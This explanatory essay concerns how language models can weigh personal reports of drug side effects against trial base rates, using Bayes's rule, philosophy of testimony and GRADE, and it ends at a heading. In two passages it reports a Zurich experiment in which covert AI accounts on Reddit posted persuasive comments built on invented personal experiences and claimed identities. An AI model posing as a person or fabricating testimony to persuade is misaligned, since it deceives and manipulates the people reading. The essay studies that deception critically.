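# How language models should weigh personal reports against base rates

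## What a personal report can show and what a base rate adds

A personal report, or anecdote, is one person's account of what happened to them, such as a product review or a forum post about a medicine. A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a defined group, before considering the details of any individual case. The two often suggest very different answers, and language models have to reconcile them whenever someone asks what a drug or treatment does to the people who take it.

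A poll published in June by KFF (2026), a US health research organisation, found that 29% of American adults use AI tools for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier. In a US survey from late 2025, 46% of people who had recently used AI for health information had asked about the side effects of medicines, according to HealthDay, a medical news service. Much of what patients say about side effects is in online discussions. TechSpot reported that Google used these discussions for a search feature called "What People Suggest", which it later dropped.

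Suppose a user asks a model whether drug X causes insomnia. The model has found a trial in which 400 people took the drug and another 400 took a placebo. It has also found a forum where 200 people have posted about the drug.

| Group | People | With insomnia | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial, taking drug X | 400 | 20 | 5% |
| Trial, taking placebo | 400 | 12 | 3% |
| Forum posters | 200 | 60 | 30% |

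A model could answer "about 5% of people get insomnia on drug X" or "about 30% do", and either answer would be based on a real count. Which number to use depends on what the user wants to know and whom each count includes.

### Four questions that one post can seem to answer

Suppose one of the 60 posters writes that she started drug X in March and has not slept properly since. A reader can take her post as an answer to any of these:

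- Did this happen to the writer?
- Did the drug cause it?
- How common is it among people who take the drug?
- Will it happen to me?

Her post is decent evidence that she slept badly, because she is describing her own experience and few people have a reason to invent a bad night. But it is still unchecked. The FDA, the US drug regulator, runs a public database of side-effect reports from patients, health professionals and manufacturers, and warns users that a report "reflects only the reporter's observations and opinions". A base rate adds little on this point, because insomnia is common enough that her claim is plausible without statistics.

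It is harder to establish from her report that the pill caused her sleeplessness, because she could not observe how she would have slept that spring without it. The FDA notes that the cause could instead be the illness being treated, another drug taken at the same time, or something else. WHO-UMC, the World Health Organization's collaborating centre for drug monitoring, publishes a scale for grading how likely it is that a drug caused the event in a single case. An assessor considers whether the timing fits, whether a disease or another drug could explain the event, and what happened when the patient stopped the drug. The top grade, "certain", usually also requires knowing what happened when the patient took the drug again. Few cases reach that grade because side effects are rarely specific to one drug, diagnostic tests are usually missing, and it is rarely ethical to give the drug again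 as a test. Most cases are therefore graded "possible" or "probable".

Here a base rate does help, because the placebo group supplies the comparison that the poster lacks. Twelve of the 400 people on placebo had insomnia. If the people on drug X would have had insomnia at the same rate without it, about 12 of their 20 cases would have happened anyway, and the drug accounts for the other 8. For a trial participant about whom we know only that they took drug X and had insomnia, the chance that the drug was responsible would then be about 8 in 20, or 40%. This estimate is uncertain, because with so few cases, chance alone could produce a gap of 8.

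One post provides almost no information about how common insomnia is among people who take drug X, because it is a single case out of an unknown number of people. Two hundred posts have the same problem, because nobody has counted the people who take the drug, sleep soundly and never visit the forum. The FDA tells users of its own much larger collection of reports that they cannot estimate from it how often an event occurs. The trial does give an estimate of 5% for people like those who took part.

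An estimate of the user's own risk of insomnia should start from the base rate. For someone who resembles the trial's participants, that is about 5%, including 3 percentage points of insomnia that would probably have occurred without the drug. The estimate should be higher for someone who already sleeps badly. The poster's experience matters to this user mainly to the extent that the two are alike.

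It is still acceptable to quote her. *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), a study of the persuasive tactics of covert AI agents in a discontinued field experiment, has a sensible rule for this. Its coders mark an anecdote as faulty reasoning about frequency only when it supports a claim about how common or probable something is. By that standard, it is fine to write "one user wrote that she had not slept properly since March" but not to add "so expect to lose sleep."

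### The group behind the number

Every base rate is measured in a particular group, called its reference class. Insomnia has one rate among people on drug X in the trial, another among adults in general, and a third among forum posters, and each rate is correct for its own group.

*Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) describes an experiment by the psychologist Icek Ajzen that shows how easily people confuse the groups. Ajzen asked people to judge whether a particular student had passed an exam. Some read that 75% of the students in the course had failed. Others read that a psychologist interested in failure had interviewed mostly students who failed, so that about 75% of his sample had done so. Although the percentage is the same, the hand-picked sample gives no basis for inferring how hard the exam was. Its failure rate is a useful base rate only for a student drawn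 from that sample, not for one drawn from the course.

The forum's 30% has the same defect, though nobody selected the posters on purpose. Selection bias is the distortion that arises when the people heard from differ from the rest. Someone lying awake on drug X has a reason to search for a thread about it that someone sleeping well lacks. So 30% is right for a random poster, but it could be far too high for a random person taking the drug. The size of the error depends on the posting ratio, which is how much more likely sufferers are to post than other users of the drug.

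### Bayes's rule and the taxicab

Once there is a base rate from a suitable group and some evidence about the particular case, Bayes's rule gives the way to combine them. It is easiest to use with odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

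The prior odds come from the base rate. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The posterior odds are the odds one should give the claim after taking the evidence into account.

Tversky and Kahneman devised the standard exercise, a problem about a taxi, in 1972. A cab hits someone at night and drives off. In that city, 85% of cabs are green and 15% are blue. A witness says the cab was blue. The court tests him in similar light and finds that he names either colour correctly 80% of the time. How probable is it that the cab was blue?

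The prior odds that the cab is blue are 15 to 85. The witness is four times as likely to say "blue" when the cab is blue (80%) as when it is green (20%), so the likelihood ratio is 4. Multiplying the prior odds by 4 gives 60 to 85, which is a probability of 60 / (60 + 85), or 41%. Counting cabs gives the same answer. Of every 100 cabs, 15 are blue, and the witness would call 12 of those blue. He would also call 17 of the 85 green cabs blue, so 12 of the 29 cabs he calls blue really are. His testimony raises the probability from 15% to 41%, but the cab is still more likely to be green. He would have to be right more than 85% of the time for blue to be more likely.

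The most common answer is 80%. Bar-Hillel (1977), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy in Probability Judgments*, gave a version of the problem to 52 people, most of them applicants sitting a university entrance exam. Their median answer was 80%, and only about one in ten came near 41%. Doctors make the same mistake with a medical version. Tversky and Kahneman recount a study that asked 60 physicians and senior students at Harvard Medical School how likely someone with a positive test result is to have a disease, if the disease affects 1 person in 1,000 and the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people. Almost half said 95%. The prior odds are 1 to 999 and, assuming the test catches every real case, the likelihood ratio is 20, so the correct answer is about 2%. Eleven of the 60 gave that answer.

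When Tversky and Kahneman left the witness out of the taxi problem, nearly everyone gave the base rate, 15%. People tend to neglect the base rate when they also have testimony about the particular cab. One explanation, which Bar-Hillel attributes to Richard Nisbett and colleagues, is that case information is "vivid, salient and concrete" while statistics are "remote, pallid and abstract". Vividness here means emotional or concrete detail that adds nothing to what a report shows about frequency or cause. A post about lying awake until four on the night before a daughter's wedding is more gripping than "I had insomnia", but each counts as one case.

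Bar-Hillel doubted that vividness fully explained why people neglect base rates, since a witness who is right 80% of the time is not very vivid. She thought people ignore the base rate because they consider it irrelevant to the case, and the evidence fits this explanation fairly well. In another version of the taxi problem, the two companies are the same size, but green cabs are involved in 85% of the accidents. That gives people a reason to suspect that green drivers are reckless, and the median answer falls to 60%, although the correct answer is still 41%. This suggests that a model should explain why the trial's 5% applies to the user, as well as quoting it.

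The wording of the numbers may matter too. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins recounts the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that base-rate neglect can disappear when a problem states frequencies, such as 12 cabs out of 29, instead of probabilities. How completely it disappears was part of a long dispute. Still, counts take no extra effort to provide, and "20 of 400" also shows how big the study was.

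The same rule works on a single case of insomnia. The trial's 8 cases due to the drug and 12 that would have happened anyway give prior odds of 8 to 12 that the drug is to blame. Suppose a patient's insomnia stopped when she quit the drug and came back when she restarted it. If that pattern is six times as probable when the drug is the cause, a figure made up for this example, the posterior odds are 48 to 12, or 4 to 1, and the probability rises from 40% to 80%. WHO-UMC cautions that no existing grading system gives a precise and reliable figure for how likely it is that a drug caused an event. The calculation still shows which details in a post deserve weight, since what happened on stopping and restarting the drug can double the probability and the daughter's wedding doesn't change it.

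### Two opposite errors

A model given both the trial and the forum can mistakenly treat the forum as a survey and tell the user that 30% of people on drug X get insomnia. De (2018), in *FDA Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS) Public Dashboard*, a set of training slides about the FDA's earlier database, tests readers on this mistake. In the example, Dr. Doe sees many reports about a product and concludes that it is risky to prescribe. The correct answer is that Dr. Doe has not made an informed decision. The number of reports also rises with media attention, lawsuits and other factors unrelated to how often the drug does harm.

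The opposite error is to dismiss what patients say because it is not a trial. A model that makes this error gives the 5% and either leaves out the 60 people or dismisses them as anecdotal. But according to De's slides, voluntary reports have detected events that clinical trials missed, and they cover groups such as children, pregnant women and the elderly. Reports are especially good for events that are rare in people not taking the drug and less useful for common ones. Insomnia affected 3% of people on placebo, which makes the forum posts somewhat less useful here. Even so, the posts may describe things that the trial's count leaves out, such as how bad the nights were or whether taking the pill in the morning helped.

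People make this kind of error too. In experiments that the psychologist Ward Edwards described in 1968, people judged which of two bags a sample of coloured chips had come from, and they revised their opinions in the right direction but not far enough. Some evidence suggests that AI tools also play down what patients write. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026), an audit of the AI search tool on the discussion site Reddit, found that the tool weakened first-person testimony in its answers more than the general-purpose models it was compared with. Only 18 of the 4,932 citations from those models, GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5, pointed to Reddit. A user who asked them what other people had experienced would therefore seldom have got an answer drawn from Reddit. This does not prove that the models give patients' reports too little weight, because citing a health agency instead is often the better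 choice.

Both errors damage calibration, which is how closely a model's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a model tells 1,000 people starting drug X that each has a 30% chance of insomnia, and about 50 of them get it, the model is badly calibrated. A model is also badly calibrated if it puts the risk of a side effect at 1 in 1,000 because no trial recorded it, when patients have been describing it for years and it turns out to affect 1 in 50.

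## Deciding how far to believe a single report

In the taxi problem, the court tested the witness and found that he was right 80% of the time. A model has no such figure for the woman who wrote that she has not slept properly since March, but it must still decide how much weight to give her post. Philosophers have argued since the eighteenth century about what that weight should rest on. They use the word "testimony" for learning something because someone says it. Most agree that people gain knowledge this way but, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*, they disagree about how and when.

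### Hume, Reid and their heirs

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that people are right to believe witnesses only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts, so kinds of report with a better record deserve more trust. He also thought reports were suspect when the witnesses contradict each other, are few, have a doubtful character, have an interest in what they say, or speak hesitantly or too vehemently. A follower of Hume reading an anonymous post about sleep would ask how often such posts turn out to be true and whether the writer had anything to gain.

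His contemporary Thomas Reid thought that trust comes before any such record. *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (Diller, 2010) quotes the central passage of Reid's *Inquiry* (1764), which describes two natural tendencies, to speak the truth and to believe what others say. Reid estimated that even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie, because people need a temptation to lie but not to tell the truth. In another passage, on the web page *T. Reid's argument*, he objected that if trust came from experience, it would grow with experience, yet children start out believing everything and become warier.

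On Reid's view, a reader should believe the post about sleep unless there is a reason to doubt it. His point about children explains how trust begins, but it is a weaker guide to how an adult should treat a forum post after years of meeting what he called "instances of deceit and falsehood".

Reid's modern followers hold that people have a right to believe what someone tells them unless they have a reason for doubt. *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, counts C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge among them. Both would accept the post by default. Coady objected that nobody could compile the general record that Hume's view seems to need. Checking Alice's reports would require Bill's, checking Bill's would require Carly's, and few people have time to confirm much history or medicine for themselves. Burge argued that a message a reader can understand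 appears to come from a rational source, and that rational sources generally present what is true.

Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, called this default right "an epistemic charter for the gullible and undiscriminating". She agreed that nobody could show that testimony in general is reliable without relying on testimony. But she thought a hearer needed only independent evidence that this speaker is trustworthy about this statement, meaning roughly that if the speaker says it, it will be true. This evidence must also be separate from the evidence about the claim. A reader who believes the woman's post only because insomnia is common is relying on the base rate and has learned nothing from her. In Bayes's rule, the evidence about the claim goes into the prior odds and the evidence about the speaker goes into the likelihood ratio.

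On Fricker's view, a reader who knows nothing about an anonymous blogger should not take the blogger's word, even if nothing looks wrong. Her critics give the counterexample of a traveller who asks a stranger in a foreign country for directions to a hotel. The traveller knows nothing about the stranger, yet seems right to believe the answer. Fricker's defenders can reply that the setting supplies evidence, since locals tend to know where the hotels are and seldom gain by misdirecting people. The post about sleep has similar support, because its writer experienced the bad nights herself and isn't selling anything.

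Jennifer Lackey takes a position between the two camps. She holds that a reader needs some reason to trust the writer, but only enough that believing the report isn't irrational, and that the writer must in fact be reliable. On her view, someone can read a post with all due care and still learn nothing from it because the writer made it up.

The strictest version of Hume's position, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines it, requires reasons for believing a report that do not themselves rest on testimony. A language model has few such reasons because it learned almost everything from text. Fricker's version is easier to satisfy in practice, because a model can check a writer against other sources as long as it does not take that writer's honesty for granted.

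*In defence of gullibility* (Michaelian, 2010) draws on research into how well people detect lies and concludes that monitoring speakers for trustworthiness is no more reliable than trusting them blindly. Other philosophers cite experiments that suggest the opposite. Still, a written post offers no face or voice to judge, so a model has little reason to believe it more because it sounds candid. The model has better reason to check whether the writer has something to sell, or whether the same words appear under another name.

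Reid's and Fricker's views lead to much the same advice for most posts. A follower of Reid trusts reports by default, but has reason for some doubt on a forum where some posts are fake. A follower of Fricker needs grounds for trust, and has some when a person with nothing to gain gives a first-hand account of an ordinary event. In both cases, Bayes's rule determines how much doubt or trust is warranted.

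### One witness, two witnesses and a copy

Suppose a man posts that his lips swelled up on his first day on drug X, which happens to 1 in 1,000 people who start the drug. Suppose also that people like him would report swollen lips 95% of the time if it had happened and 1% of the time if it had not, whether by mistake or as a joke. Of 100,000 people starting the drug, 100 would have swollen lips, and 95 of them would report it. Of the other 99,900, 999 would report it anyway. So 95 of the 1,094 reports, or 8.7%, would be true. His post makes it almost 90 times as probable that his lips swelled, but the report is still probably false.

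Then his wife posts that she saw the swelling. If she is as reliable as he is and writes independently, her report multiplies the odds by 95 again, and the probability rises to 90%. If instead a stranger copies the man's post to another site, the copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the probability, because the stranger would have copied the post whether or not the story was true.

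| Evidence | Odds that his lips swelled | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No report | 1 to 999 | 0.1% |
| His post | 95 to 999 | 8.7% |
| His post and a copy of it | 95 to 999 | 8.7% |
| His post and his wife's independent post | 9,025 to 999 | 90% |

Most people with swollen lips never post about them, but this need not affect the calculation, which depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities. If only one in ten of the people who would report swelling when asked posts about it, the probabilities fall to 9.5% and 0.1%, and the likelihood ratio is still 95.

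Independence here means that once we know whether the man's lips swelled, learning that he posted doesn't change the probability that his wife will post. A married couple's posts may well not be independent. If she would back up his story half the time even when it was false, her post has a likelihood ratio of only 95/50, or 1.9, and raises the probability from 8.7% to about 15%.

Independence matters so much because enough independent reports can make up for very unreliable witnesses. If people would report an event 60% of the time when it happened and 55% of the time when it did not, one report is almost no evidence, but 80 independent reports that agree would make a 1-in-1,000 event more likely than not. It is easy to find 80 agreeing posts in a thread where everyone has read the first one, but together they may be little better evidence than a single post. A model that finds the same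 story on five sites therefore has to work out how many people wrote it.

Each of the 60 forum posters with insomnia describes their own sleep rather than a shared event, so one person's post does little to confirm that another slept badly.

### Miracles and lottery numbers

Hume applied his view of testimony to the hardest case he could find, a miracle, which he defined as a violation of a law of nature. Only uniform experience can establish such a law, so the evidence against a miracle is as strong as evidence from experience can be. His maxim was that testimony can establish a miracle only if "its falsehood would be more miraculous" than the event. If someone told him that a dead man had come back to life, he would ask whether it was more probable that this had happened or that the person was lying or mistaken. He thought no recorded miracle met this test, partly because people enjoy surprise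 and wonder and too readily repeat stories of marvels.

This way of reasoning can mislead someone whose experience is narrow. Hume's example is an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince reasoned correctly, although the reports were true. The prince had applied a sound base rate for a hot country to a cold one. Hume observed in a footnote that people in Sumatra had never seen water in a Russian winter and so could not be sure what it would do there.

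Richard Price, a minister and mathematician, prepared Bayes's essay on probability for publication. Stigler (2018), in *Richard Price, the First Bayesian*, credits Price with roughly half of the essay and argues that his motive was to refute Hume on miracles, an aim Price made public in 1767. Price replied to Hume that people believe reports of very improbable events every day. The chance that a particular ticket will win a large lottery is far smaller than the chance that a newspaper will make a mistake, yet everyone believes the paper when it prints the winning number. If readers had to weigh the improbability of that number winning against the unreliability of the newspaper, none of them should believe the report.

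Suppose a lottery has 1,000 tickets and a newspaper prints the right winning number 90% of the time. When it errs, it is equally likely to print any of the wrong numbers. It reports that ticket 79 won. The prior odds that 79 won are 1 to 999. If 79 did win, the newspaper would print 79 with a probability of 90%. If another ticket won, the probability of printing 79 would be 1 in 9,990, because the newspaper would have to make a mistake and then print 79 rather than any of the other 998 wrong numbers. The likelihood ratio is therefore 8,991 and the posterior odds are 9 to 1, so a reader should be 90% sure that 79 won. With more tickets, 79 would be less likely to win but also less likely to be printed by mistake, and these effects cancel, so the reader should still be 90% sure.

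Price then wrongly extended this to a witness who errs one time in ten and says that someone has drawn a black ball from a heap of 99 white balls and one black. Because there are only two colors, the witness can only mistake a white ball for a black one. In 1,000 draws, about 10 balls would be black, and the witness would call 9 of them black. He would also call 99 of the 990 white balls black. Only 9 of his 108 reports of a black ball would be true, or about 8%. In this case the rarity of the event does weaken the report, as Hume said it should.

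So both men can be right, because the answer depends on how probable this exact false report is. Hume's maxim holds even in the lottery case if "its falsehood" means a false report that 79 won, which is one-ninth as probable as a true one. But then the maxim is little more than advice to believe whichever is more probable.

Price himself saw that a false report is much more likely to name ticket 79 if the person announcing the number has bet on it. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace later calculated that if one false report in nine would name 79, the probability that 79 won falls from 90% to 7.5%. On Hume's account, reports of miracles are more like the case with the bet, because religious zeal and the love of wonder push mistaken witnesses towards the same sort of story.

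Forum posts differ in the same way. In a thread called "Insomnia on drug X?", careless writers will mostly err in the same direction, so agreement among them is weak evidence. Agreement is stronger evidence when two strangers who haven't read each other's posts both mention an odd detail that nobody asked about, such as water tasting of pennies until the evening. A mistaken writer could have come up with thousands of other details, so coincidence is a poor explanation. Laplace worked through a case in which two independent witnesses, who tell the truth 90% and 70% of the time, say that the same number came out of an urn. The odds that they are right are 21 to 1 if the urn held only two numbers, and 2,079 to 1 if it held 100.

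Price also imagined a newspaper whose reports of uncommon events had proved true two times in three, and he argued that its next such report deserves the same trust. He was right, because the newspaper's record already reflects how rare those events are. If somebody had checked 300 posts about swollen lips and confirmed 200 of them, a model could give the next similar post a probability of two-thirds. Applying the 1 in 1,000 base rate as well would count the rarity twice. Hardly anyone keeps such records for forum posts, so a model usually has to start from the base rate.

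### What the writer could observe

Price limited his argument to events that the senses can judge, such as the colour of a ball. Much of what people write about medicines goes beyond what the senses can judge. Suppose the woman's full post makes four statements.

| Statement | What she had to go on | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|
| "I started drug X in March." | Her memory, perhaps a label | Usually reliable |
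| "I slept badly from week two." | Her own nights | Good evidence, though the date may be a little off |
| "The drug did it." | The order of events | Weak evidence about the cause |
| "Everyone on this stuff gets it." | Other posts she has read | Almost no evidence about frequency |

Her memory and honesty are reasons to believe what she reports about her nights, but she can still be wrong about the cause. This is why Fricker ties trustworthiness to a particular utterance rather than to the speaker in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a similar example of friends who are very reliable about which music they like but much less reliable about politics.

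Bayes's rule shows how little the third statement adds. Suppose that 90% of people whose insomnia was caused by the drug would blame it, and that 60% of people whose insomnia began after they started the drug but had another cause would blame it too. These figures are invented, but people do readily suspect a new pill. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5. For a trial participant with insomnia, the prior odds that the drug caused it were 8 to 12. If she blamed the drug, the odds would become 12 to 12, and the probability would rise from 40% to 50%. Even if everyone whom the drug had harmed blamed it, the probability would reach only about 53%.

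A model should keep the statement in consideration, because people sometimes give a conclusion without the observations behind it. The writer may blame the drug because she slept well during the three days when she ran out of tablets. She could observe this, and a few case reports contain enough of this kind of detail to show cause. A model should look for such detail before treating "the drug did it" as a guess.

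Words that look like plain description can also contain inferences. One poster may write "insomnia" after two bad nights and another after two bad months, while a trial may count only cases that meet a set definition. "I was awake until four most nights" is more informative than "insomnia", though less tidy.

### Posts with no experience behind them

The reports discussed so far came from real people who took the drug, but a seller can also post praise for his own product or invent complaints about a competitor's. That seller is an example of Hume's witness with an interest in what he affirms. Like the man with money on ticket 79, he will choose a false report that makes him money.

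Language models have made first-person stories much easier to invent. *How Far Did They Go?* examines an experiment in which researchers at the University of Zurich ran undisclosed AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people debate views they are willing to reconsider. Between November 2024 and March 2025, 33 or 34 accounts posted 1,532 comments. The system generated 16 candidate replies for each comment, and a language model ranked them to choose which one to post. The accounts claimed a first-person identity in 42.9% of the comments and appealed to personal experience in 64.7%. Some comments invoked professional authority or personal trauma. All of these experiences were invented. The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, and Reddit banned the accounts.

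The percentages are approximate because a language model coded the comments. A check of 100 identity labels found no systematic errors, but validation of the labels for appeals to experience relied on earlier work. The comments were arguments in a debate forum, so they don't indicate what share of posts about a medicine are fake. They do show that software can produce many claims of personal experience and that some of these claims persuade people. According to publicly reported totals, each account received between 6 and 12 of the marks that users award to comments that changed their minds.

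This weakens the case for trusting posts by default. Reid's estimate of a hundred truths for every lie described people, who lie only when tempted. Burge's argument is also weaker, because a fluent and intelligible account of a sleepless night no longer implies that anyone had one. Someone who accepts either argument could still trust posts in general, but would have to treat the known presence of fakes as a reason for caution.

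Fakes do the most damage to reports of rare events. In the swollen-lips case, suppose fabrication raised the probability of a false report from 1% to 5%. The likelihood ratio would fall from 95 to 19, and the probability that the man's story was true would fall from 8.7% to 1.9%. More posts would not help if the same operator wrote them all, because 30 accounts controlled by one person count as at most one witness. The Reddit experiment's 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so they did not amount to faked agreement, but the same method could be used to produce it.

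Style is a poor guide to which posts are genuine. *How Far Did They Go?* cites several studies in which people struggled to tell AI-written text from human writing. Better clues are whether the account existed before the product, whether it posts about unrelated things, and whether anyone profits from the claim. None of this is proof, and a model that sees only the text of a post can check very little of it. It can still be more cautious about a post that names a shop than about one that complains of a bad night.

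### Disbelieving patients

Too much suspicion is also a mistake, and it can wrong the speaker. In 2007 the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not the Fricker of *Against Gullibility*) used the term "testimonial injustice" for cases where a hearer gives someone less credit than she deserves because of a prejudice about the kind of person she is. A doctor who discounts a woman's account of her sleepless nights because he assumes that women exaggerate treats her unfairly. He also reasons badly, because he gives a low likelihood ratio to a report of something she was in an excellent position to observe.

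A model that dismisses every patient's post as "merely anecdotal" makes the same error of reasoning. Miranda Fricker's argument gives a good reason to avoid this error, although it differs from the injustice she described because it need not involve prejudice against any group. By default, a model should accept an ordinary first-hand account of a symptom as evidence enough that the symptom occurred. It should have some grounds for doubt before using phrases that suggest it, such as "claims to have slept badly".

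Her argument is about whether to believe people's reports, however, and believing them does not show how common a problem is. If a model accepts that all 60 forum posters slept badly, the figure of 60 in 200 stays the same, because all 60 reports were already counted as true. The model can therefore tell a user that about 5% of people in the trial had insomnia without doubting any of the posters.

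Disbelief can still distort a base rate indirectly. The trial's 20 cases of insomnia are only those that somebody recorded, so if the investigators dismissed some participants' complaints, the true rate among the participants was higher than 5%. That possibility would be a reason to find out how the trial collected its reports of side effects.

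## Finding the base rate and judging how good it is

If a user asks how many people get insomnia on drug X, the answer should be about 5 in 100. If they ask how many get it because of the drug, the answer should be about 2 in 100, which is the difference between the drug and placebo groups. These questions are easy to confuse because people may phrase either one as "does drug X cause insomnia?"

With only 400 people in each group, any of these figures could be too high or too low by chance. The 95% intervals below show roughly which true values are compatible with the counts.

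| Question | Best estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| How many people get insomnia on drug X? | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| How many get it on placebo? | 3% | 1.7% to 5.2% |
| How many more get it because of drug X? | 2 points | 0.8 points fewer to 4.9 points more |

The interval for the drug's own effect includes zero, so the drug may not cause insomnia at all. The earlier estimate that the drug caused 40% of the cases among people taking it is even less certain, and the data are consistent with anything from none to about 70%.

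That 40% comes from a formula that works for any drug. The share of reports the drug causes is the rate ratio minus 1, divided by the rate ratio, where the rate ratio is the rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo. For drug X the ratio is 5/3, so the share is 0.4. *Effect of statin therapy on muscle symptoms* (Reith, Baigent and colleagues, 2022) applied the formula to statins, which lower cholesterol, using records of 123,940 people from 19 trials. Over about four years, 27.1% of those on a statin and 26.6% of those on placebo reported muscle pain or weakness. In the first year the rate ratio was 1.07, so the statin caused about one in 15 of that year's reports. The statement that 27% of people on statins get muscle pain would be accurate, but most readers would take it to mean that statins cause nearly all of that pain.

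### Choosing the group

The 5% describes everyone who took drug X in the trial. Suppose the user is 70 and takes the low dose, and the investigators published a breakdown by age and dose.

| Group taking drug X | With insomnia | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 20 of 400 | 5% | 3.3% to 7.6% |
| Over 65 | 8 of 80 | 10% | 5.2% to 18.5% |
| On the low dose | 12 of 300 | 4% | 2.3% to 6.9% |
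| Over 65 and on the low dose | 5 of 60 | 8.3% | 3.6% to 18.1% |

The user belongs to all four groups, so the same trial gives risk estimates ranging from 4% to 10%. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. The logician John Venn, quoted in *Risk and Blameworthiness by Degree*, wrote that any individual thing belongs to "an indefinite number of different classes". Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that treating a probability as a degree of belief instead of a frequency doesn't avoid the problem, because every major interpretation of probability has its own version of it. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, argued similarly that a doctor who calls a probability a personal belief must still decide which facts about the patient it should depend on.

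The group that matches the user most closely is often too small to give a reliable base rate. *Probability, clinical decision making and hypothesis testing* gives the example of a gynaecologist asked to base a diagnosis only on patients of the same age, height, hair colour and social background. Even a very large study would contain too few of them. In the drug X trial, the 60 people who match on both age and dose give an interval more than three times as wide as the full 400 do. That interval includes the 5% average, so the data don't show that this user's risk differs from it.

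A model should therefore narrow the group only by features that plausibly affect the outcome, and stop when the group gets small. If the outcome is sleep, it could narrow by age or dose, which could well affect sleep, but not by hair colour.

A model can also get some of the benefit of a close match without losing so much data, by taking the rate ratio from the whole trial and the background rate from a survey of people like the user. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025), a guide to judging medical evidence, notes that people's risk of a problem without treatment varies a good deal, but that a treatment usually multiplies that risk by a similar amount. If 9% of people over 65 have insomnia without the drug, a ratio of 5/3 gives 15% with it, or 6 points more. Because the trial's ratio is uncertain, the true rate with the drug could be anywhere from about 7% to 30%. The survey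 must also define insomnia as the trial did.

The ratio can change with dose and time. In *Assessment of adverse effects attributed to statin therapy in product labels*, Reith, Blackwell and colleagues (2026) found that statins overall raised the rate of abnormal results on one type of liver test by 41%, while the highest dose of atorvastatin more than doubled it. In the earlier muscle study, people who had no muscle symptoms in the first year were no more likely to report them afterwards on a statin than on placebo, so a model should not give someone in their fourth year of treatment the estimate for someone just starting.

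A model should name the group its base rate comes from. *'People like you?'* (2018), an interview study of people with high blood pressure, found that about half doubted that a risk tool could apply to them, many because "people who are similar to you" didn't seem similar enough. A description like "among 80 people over 65 who took the drug" lets readers check how similar the group is to them. It won't satisfy everyone, since some interviewees thought no population statistic could apply to an individual.

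### The evidence hierarchy and GRADE

The quality of a base rate also depends on the kind of study behind it. Gordon Guyatt, a doctor at McMaster University in Canada, introduced the term "evidence-based medicine" in 1991, and a working group he led set out the approach the following year. The group wanted doctors to rely less on intuition, unsystematic experience and theories of how the body works, and more on clinical research. Their movement popularised the evidence hierarchy, which ranks study types by how well they guard against error. The hierarchy built on a scheme that a Canadian task force had published in 1979. Most versions put randomised trials and reviews of them at the top, followed by studies that compare treated and untreated people without randomising them, and then case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients.

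A case report is usually more careful than a forum post, but it also lacks a comparison group and a count of everyone who took the drug. A randomised trial provides a fair comparison because it assigns the drug by chance, so the groups differ only by luck at the start.

Ranking by study type alone would put a bad trial above an excellent study of another kind. GRADE (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation) is a widely used system that treats study type as a starting point. *Core GRADE 4* (Guyatt, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a simplified version with four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and other evidence about a treatment's effects starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating if the studies are open to bias, have conflicting or imprecise results, or fit the question poorly. They also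 lower it if they strongly suspect that unfavourable studies went unpublished.

Here is how a reviewer might rate the evidence that drug X causes insomnia.

| Step | Trial | Forum |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | High | Low |
| Open to bias? | No change, if nobody knew who had the drug | Down one, as there is no comparison group |
| Imprecise? | Down one, as the interval includes no effect | Already at the lowest level |
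| Poor fit? | No change for an adult like the participants, but down one for a child | Already at the lowest level |
| Result for a similar adult | Moderate | Very low |

Reviewers can also raise the rating of a well-conducted non-randomised study. They consider going up one level if the treatment at least doubles or halves the risk, and two levels if it changes the risk more than fivefold, because hidden differences between groups rarely produce gaps that large. For example, the odds of sudden infant death were more than four times as high for babies who slept on their fronts as for babies who slept on their backs. Reviewers can also count it in a study's favour if risk rises with dose, though this pattern can mislead. Several studies found more pancreatic cancer the more coffee people drank, because smoking caused the cancer and heavy smokers drank more coffee.

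The forum's 30% is ten times the placebo group's 3%, but it doesn't qualify for the full two levels because the posters differ from the trial's participants in ways that could easily explain the gap, such as their reasons for posting.

Unpublished studies can distort even a base rate from trials. Guyatt and colleagues describe a study of 74 antidepressant trials registered with the FDA. The FDA judged 38 of them positive, and 37 of those were published. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were not published and 11 were published as if their results had been positive. A model that reads only journals would get too favourable a picture of the trial results.

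Trials have less of an advantage when the question is how many people on drug X get insomnia, whatever the cause. A study that followed 50,000 ordinary patients might answer that better than a trial of 400 volunteers. GRADE's guidance for questions about prognosis lets such studies start at high certainty, and *Aneurysm Sac Expansion After EVAR* followed that guidance in a review of patients after artery repair. Studies of this kind can also settle questions of cause if the harm hardly ever happens without the treatment. Guyatt and colleagues give the example of a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy. It found bleeding in 1.64 per 1,000 and perforation of the bowel in 0.85 per 1,000, and it needed no comparison group because bowels seldom perforate by themselves. It did need a count of everyone who had the procedure, which the forum lacks.

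### What placebo showed about statins

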